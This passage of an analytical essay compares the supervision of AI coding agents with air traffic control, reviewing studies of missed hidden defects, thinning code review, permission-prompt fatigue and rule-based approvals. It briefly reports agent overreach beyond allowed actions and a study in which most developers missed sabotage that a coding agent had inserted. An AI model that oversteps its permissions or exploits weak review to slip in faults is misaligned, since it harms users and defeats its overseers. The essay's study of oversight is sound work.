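As traffic rises, controllers adapt a method that already works well in light traffic. Recent experiments suggest that many people supervising AI agents lack such a method, even when they supervise only one.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that the automatic checks caught in another two, and made a mistake that they missed in the last two. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

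Participants left 43 of the 71 hidden defects unresolved, or 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually done some checking, since in 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required automatic checks. But the checking often missed the point:

| Stage reached | Hidden defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
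| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have shown this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

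Tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. If an agent worked for 18 minutes between reviews, a person could keep about 2.7 agents busy by spending 10.8 minutes on each output, or 4.1 by spending 5.8 minutes. This comparison exaggerates how much careful checking reduces the number of agents a person can keep busy, because the times cover whole tasks, and fixing a defect takes longer than overlooking it. Even so, trying to keep more agents busy would push people towards the shorter time, which went with missed defects.

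An observer would have had trouble seeing the difference. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they resolved the defect and 43% on tasks where they missed it, so the more careful person could look less active. Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not distinguish the two outcomes. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but mainly when compared with each person's usual ratings.

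Scrutiny also seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Skill helped, as it does for controllers. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants resolved 28% of the defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three tasks. Their checks seemed better targeted in the second half but were no more frequent.

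Similar lapses occurred with agents that operate a computer on the user's behalf. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people working with an agent got one of nine attempts wrong on the first task, five of ten on the second and ten of twelve on the third. Many participants looked mainly at the final result, and some had doubts about the agent's process but decided not to check. A redesigned interface made people faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. Long and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted.

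People may also know less about work that an agent has done for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used coding agents scored lower than chatbot users on questions about the code, such as recalling names in it or stating what a function was for. They did about as well at explaining how a change to the code would affect the website, perhaps because those questions were too easy. A supervisor who knows less about the code has less information to work from when something unexpected happens, like a controller who has lost part of the picture.

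None of these experiments varied the number of agents, so they can't show that load causes people to check less. But they are still evidence against one version of the abrupt-failure prediction, in which missed errors stay rare until the person reaches some limit. If people already miss most hidden defects with one agent, missed errors are common from the start.

### Several agents at once

Long and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of adding agents. They gave 16 developers two small software projects, with 20 minutes and six tasks for each. The developers used ordinary coding tools for one project, and for the other they also had ParallelPilot. This tool helps divide work between agents, records what each has done and has a dashboard showing which ones need attention.

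| Average per participant | Ordinary tools | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Participants ran more agents but found that tracking them took less effort. This looks like what Sperandio saw in controllers, whose workload could fall when they changed method even though traffic had grown. The differences in agents, tasks and tracking effort were statistically significant, but participants did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong.

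The resemblance is only partial, because the researchers supplied the easier method rather than seeing whether people would find one. The software also took over some of the tracking, so the saving may not have come from giving each agent less attention. Participants did not have to review code or merge it into a larger project, which takes up all of the supervisor's time in the fan-out example. The researchers checked that each task reported as complete had a matching change, but they did not search for hidden defects. Participants could therefore have worked faster and missed more without the results showing it.

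The tasks may also have limited the number of agents. Each project had six tasks, but two changed the same file and two others had to be done in sequence, so starting all six at once would have caused problems. The average peak of 3.25 agents may therefore reflect the tasks as much as people's capacity. Olsen and Goodrich called this task saturation, and it can make a person's capacity look lower than it is.

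Most other experiments on supervising agents while doing something else use a single agent. In *Sidekick* (2026), for example, 30 people did arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents software for steering several long-running agents, but leaves experiments in which people steer many agents live to future work.

In a direct test, researchers would give the same people one, two, four and eight agents in random order. They would plant errors of known severity in the agents' work and record what each person opened, changed and approved, along with workload ratings. As with controllers, they would need to analyse each person separately, because averaging across people can hide an abrupt change in an individual.

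### Rules written in advance

A supervisor can save effort by writing one set of rules instead of deciding about every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this saving directly in an experiment where some participants approved an agent's actions case by case and others wrote rules for what it could do. Overreach meant actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

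In the initial sample, people who wrote rules blocked a share of overreach 25 percentage points lower than people who approved actions individually. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from about 10 to 40 points, because only 16 people wrote rules and 34 approved case by case. Both groups let the agent complete nearly all the actions it needed. Writing rules kept the agent's work going but weakened protection against overreach, the reverse of what happened with the stack at Orly.

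Approving each action was also unreliable, since those participants let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%). The experiment doesn't test whether people write more general rules when they have more agents, but it shows that if they do, they may save effort and be less protected.

### What the comparison with controllers requires

Controllers can protect safety while cutting service partly because the FAA ranks their duties. People who supervise AI agents often have a list of requirements that isn't ranked. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed did say they checked important work more carefully, and one participant in the experiment put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. But judging how much a task matters doesn't tell a reviewer which checks within it to keep. Without a ranking, a hurried reviewer may fix style problems, which are easy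 to see, and miss a mistaken refund.

People also need to see demand early enough to change method. A controller can see aircraft approaching the sector and gets warnings of predicted conflicts. Someone supervising agents can count them, but can't see which of them has made a mistake. Before using the ParallelPilot dashboard, 11 of the 16 participants said they missed changes in their agents' status, and ten were unsure when to intervene. The dashboard helped them notice when an agent had finished or needed them, and their rating for this rose from 3.63 to 6.19 out of 7. But an agent can report that it has finished when its work is wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents working faster than people can review, and warns that this can go on for a long time before any visible failure.

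Most importantly, the less demanding methods have to catch the worst errors. At Orly, the stack still kept waiting aircraft apart. The comparable shortcut for code is to accept whatever passes the automatic checks, but the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed every check. With gaps like this, workload may still stay level as agents are added, but serious errors will get through from the start and increase with the volume of work. The nearest equivalent to the stack may be a technical limit that doesn't depend on anyone's attention, such as letting agents work only on a copy of a customer database. A supervisor too busy to read an agent's commands could still miss a mistake, but it would not delete the real customer records.

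## Workplace records of people supervising AI agents

Workplace records can show how people supervise agents over months in their own jobs, whereas experiments cover an hour or so. Few of these records count how many agents each person was running. Most begin when an agent's work reaches other people as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before someone merges it. The closest equivalent to a rising aircraft count is therefore usually a rising number of pull requests per reviewer.

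### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed records come from a software company whose chief technology officer gave engineers a year, in June 2025, to double their productivity with AI, measured by pull requests merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

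By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more developers were active. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

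The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these shares to 100 pull requests before the change and to the 310 that developers opened in the same length of time afterwards.

| What people did | Of 100 pull requests before | Of 310 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
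| Reviewed them and wrote a comment | 39 | About 65 |
| Approved them without comment | 50 | About 146 |
| Did not review them | 11 | About 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but there were also more reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have been able to do only a limited amount of careful review, much as a controller has a limited number of minutes in an hour. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a typical approval without comment covered more code.

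This supports the prediction that people read less of each output as the number of outputs grows. But comments are a rough measure of reading, since a reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to say. The developers who ran the agents were colleagues of the reviewers and may also have read the code before opening the pull request, but the records don't show how carefully.

The company used software to make up some of the difference. The share of pull requests that an automated AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began approving some pull requests automatically. By then, a queue had already formed. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took 63 hours or more from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The wait across all pull requests came back down,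 mainly because more of them bypassed human review. Controllers also switch to a method that takes less work per aircraft as traffic rises, but at this company managers made part of the switch.

Software may not be an equal substitute for a human reviewer. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) analysed 3,109 pull requests and found that developers merged 45% of those reviewed only by software and 68% of those reviewed only by people. The paper attributes the gap to noisy comments from the software, but people may also have left less promising work to the software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the merged share fell only from 91% to 85%.

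### Why a flat revert rate proves little

If hurried reviewers let more faults through, developers should later have to revert, or undo, more changes. But He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, not as proof that reviewers stayed careful.

Flat reverts can hide very different outcomes, as some invented figures for 1,000 pull requests show:

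| | Careful review | Hurried review, same code | Hurried review, better code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious faults in the code | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Faults that reviewers stop | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Faults that get through | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Faults that developers notice and revert | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Faults still in use | 4 | 12 | 4 |

Developers revert four changes in every column. When reviewers take their time, developers notice half of the faults that get through, so four stay in use. When reviewers hurry over the same code, developers notice only a quarter, so twelve stay in use. It is plausible that developers would notice a smaller share if fewer people have read the code. But if agents write better code, hurried review may leave no more faults in use than before.

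Developers can also repair a fault instead of reverting the change that caused it. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds and 1.4 times as many reverts. The extra fixes may repair new faults, or old ones that nobody had found time for. Some of the increase may not be real, because the researchers sorted pull requests by title and AI tools write titles that are easier to classify.

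They also checked whether AI-written work needed more repairs afterwards. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of such work, but their chance of opening a new feature rose by about as much, so they were probably just busier. The check covered only fixes by the same developer within two weeks, so it missed any fault that surfaced later or that a colleague repaired.

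The prediction that missed errors stay rare and then jump is therefore untested at this company, and a jump could have happened without anyone recording it.

### Reviews in public projects

Records from public projects cover more reviewers but show a less consistent pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 reviewers of agent-written code, who gave 11,429 reviews. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

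The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Slower reviews with fewer comments would fit a growing backlog, but the researchers did not measure how much work each reviewer had waiting.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in its public sample had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. In the company study, which two of the same researchers worked on, the share without human review rose instead, from 11% to 32%.

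The public result and the habituation result can both be true, since more pull requests may get a review while each review becomes shallower. The public result is harder to reconcile with the company result. The company may have left review to software because its volume tripled, while public projects may have started with unusually casual review habits and tightened them. Neither study recorded enough about individual reviewers' workloads to test this explanation.

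The measured amount of independent review also depends on how the developer who started the agent is counted. Agarwal and colleagues cite findings that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, against 21.5% for human-written ones. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

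Merge times are just as ambiguous. In one set of public projects, developers or their software merged 57.7% of the accepted agent pull requests within six minutes, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). Pull requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Six minutes may be enough for a review. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that focused people read 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, so a 61-line change would take about one and a half to three minutes to read. The developer may also have read the change before opening the pull request, or software may have merged it without anyone reading it.

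Comparisons of comments on agent-written and human-written code disagree too:

- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones on average, but that agents' work merged faster.
- *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) also found slightly more discussion of agents' work, but a longer median time to merge.
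- *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 22%.

These comparisons are between kinds of author. They can't show whether the same reviewer comments less when there is more to review.

Reviews may also be moving to places the records don't cover. Developers increasingly discuss and correct code in conversation with the agent, which leaves no comment on the pull request. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) warns that a company's reported 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without review could appear to grow further for this reason, even if people reviewed every change. For *Who Approved This?* (2026), researchers at a financial technology startup had to ask its two engineers privately whether they read every changed line, because the merge records didn't show this.

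### Approving what agents do

Supervisors also make decisions while an agent is working. Many coding agents ask permission before running a command, and users can approve each command or let the agent continue without asking. The largest logs of these choices come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and has an interest in showing that people can safely give it more freedom.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from a user's instruction until the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.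 The Decoder, a technology news site, described the rise in interruptions as slight.

The rise in interruptions may not reflect closer watching. Someone with a 5% chance of interrupting a one-minute turn has a 9.75% chance of interrupting a two-minute turn if they watch the same way. If experienced users' turns last about twice as long, that alone would explain the increase. Their turns are probably longer, since automatic approval removes pauses. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, a novice's instruction led to about five agent actions and an expert's to about twelve. However, Anthropic's own AI model judged users' expertise at the task, which is not the same as long experience with the agent.

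Not all interruptions were corrections. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct the agent (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The logs don't show how long a mistake had been visible before the user stepped in, so they can't be used to test the prediction of later intervention.

Permission settings give some support to the prediction that people will approve actions in batches, since one setting can cover many actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. However, the logs link these choices to individual users and their experience, not to the number of agents they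 were running.

Users approved 97% of the individual prompts they saw. The company used this figure to argue for replacing prompts with its own automated check, but a high approval rate doesn't prove users were careless, since nearly all the commands may have been harmless. Users did reject 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work.

People who check an agent's plans more closely than its individual commands may be guarding the service they receive more than their protection against harm. A plan mainly determines whether users get what they want, while a single command can delete their files. This behavior may therefore differ from Sperandio's finding that people under load protect what matters most. Nobody has recorded both kinds of check at different loads, so we don't know which one people drop first as load rises.

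### Prompts that people stop reading

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall could be due to fatigue, or people who click through prompts quickly may have seen more of them. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than an employee would. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, which contradicts the idea that serious misses stay rare until a supervisor reaches some limit, at least for this kind of check.

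Smaller studies suggest why people stop reading permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 users of AI agents described their habits before an experiment. Three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

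*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files. Users' approval decisions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent was acting under automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script does. Like accident reports, these reports leave out sessions in which automatic approval did no harm.

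More agents would presumably produce more prompts per hour, and so more fatigue, but none of these studies tested this by varying the number of agents.

### How many agents people run

Most people who use agents at work may not yet run many at once. In *agents on a leash agentic ai remains mostly monitored at work* (2026), a survey by the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 59% of respondents used agents, up from 31% a year earlier. Most of the work involved a single agent, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

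Higher figures often count something other than agents per person. Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* reports a median of five agents and a mean of 10.7, but these figures are per team, and one answer of 256 raised the mean. Temporal also sells software for running AI agents. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of agent pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's. Several developers on one project could produce that overlap, and a pull request can stay open long after the agent has finished.

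Long and colleagues' interviews with 14 developers provide better evidence about individuals, although the researchers chose the developers for their experience with several agents. The most agents each developer had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who had handed small tasks to 20 cloud sessions. All 14 described extra work in coordinating and monitoring the agents.

Some developers had already cut back on reading the agents' output. One found the agents' long logs overwhelming and asked for summaries. Another read the agents' notes but not the code. This fits the prediction that supervisors will read less. A colleague might never notice the change, because the developer still approves the code.

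Nine had written reusable instructions or similar material for their agents. This resembles putting aircraft on a standard route, but people also reuse instructions for a single agent to save typing. The prediction that instructions become more uniform as people supervise more agents remains untested until someone compares what the same person writes for two agents and for eight.

The developers also missed errors and requests for clarification, sometimes finding that an agent had stopped some time earlier. One couldn't remember what they had asked for in another window, and another called the work a little more tiring. These complaints don't fit a steady workload very well, but nobody asked the developers to rate their workload with different numbers of agents, so we don't know whether their ratings would level off as they added agents.

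Review may limit the number of agents long before the software does. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, the programmer Simon Willison says he was sceptical about running several agents because he could only use their code as fast as he could review it. According to figures that Long and colleagues cite, agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, so one agent writing continuously would keep between 3.5 and 10 people busy reading. Real agents need fewer readers because they pause to run tests and wait for answers.

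The table sets these records against the predictions from air traffic control.

| Prediction as agents multiply | Verdict | What the records lack |
|---|---|---|
| Read less of each output | Supported | A measure of reading, not just comments |
| Approve in batches | Partly supported | Approvals by people running different numbers of agents |
| Give uniform instructions | Untested | One person's instructions to few agents and to many |
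| Drop secondary checks first | Untested | Separate counts of minor and serious checks as load rises |
| Intervene later | Untested | The time from an agent's visible mistake to its correction |
| Report level workload for a while | Untested | Repeated ratings from the same person |
| Fail abruptly | Partly contradicted | A count of the faults that nobody noticed |

### Less checking or better agents?

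People might check less because agents make fewer mistakes, rather than because people are short of time. That would be sensible, and it would produce much of the same evidence as time pressure. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agents in *Habituation at the Gate* also received updates during the study, and the study did not directly measure whether the code improved.

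The researchers looked for signs that the code had improved. Agent pull requests did not get smaller over time, and people who reviewed several agents became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts (9 to 10 percentage points). This suggests a change in the reviewers more than in any one product, although all the products could have improved together. Approval also rose with a reviewer's experience, and the calendar date had little separate effect. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same result with identical coefficients, but it uses the same collection of pull requests, so it isn't independent confirmation. Experience and date are also hard to separate because they increase together for any one reviewer.

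The company records are better evidence against the reliability explanation. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, people were no less likely to review the AI-written ones. They wrote about 9% more comments on them and took about 20% longer between first looking and merging. If reviewers had cut back because they trusted AI, the AI-written work should have received less attention than the rest. The decline seems to have affected all the work, as a shortage of time would. But the changes the company labelled as AI-written may have been unusual, and by the end few pull requests without the label were left for comparison.

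Better agents could also make it reasonable to check each pull request less, but that might still not be safe overall. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, the rate of serious faults per pull request would have to fall by about two-thirds to keep the total number written from rising. If reviewers also caught a smaller share of faults, the rate would have to fall further to keep the number that get past review from rising.

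A company could tell the two explanations apart by planting harmless faults in pull requests, with its reviewers' general consent, and removing any they missed before the code went into use. If reviewers caught a smaller share of the faults in busy weeks than in quiet ones, better agents could not be the reason, because the planted faults would be equally serious in both. An equal share would mean that load was not weakening their checks.
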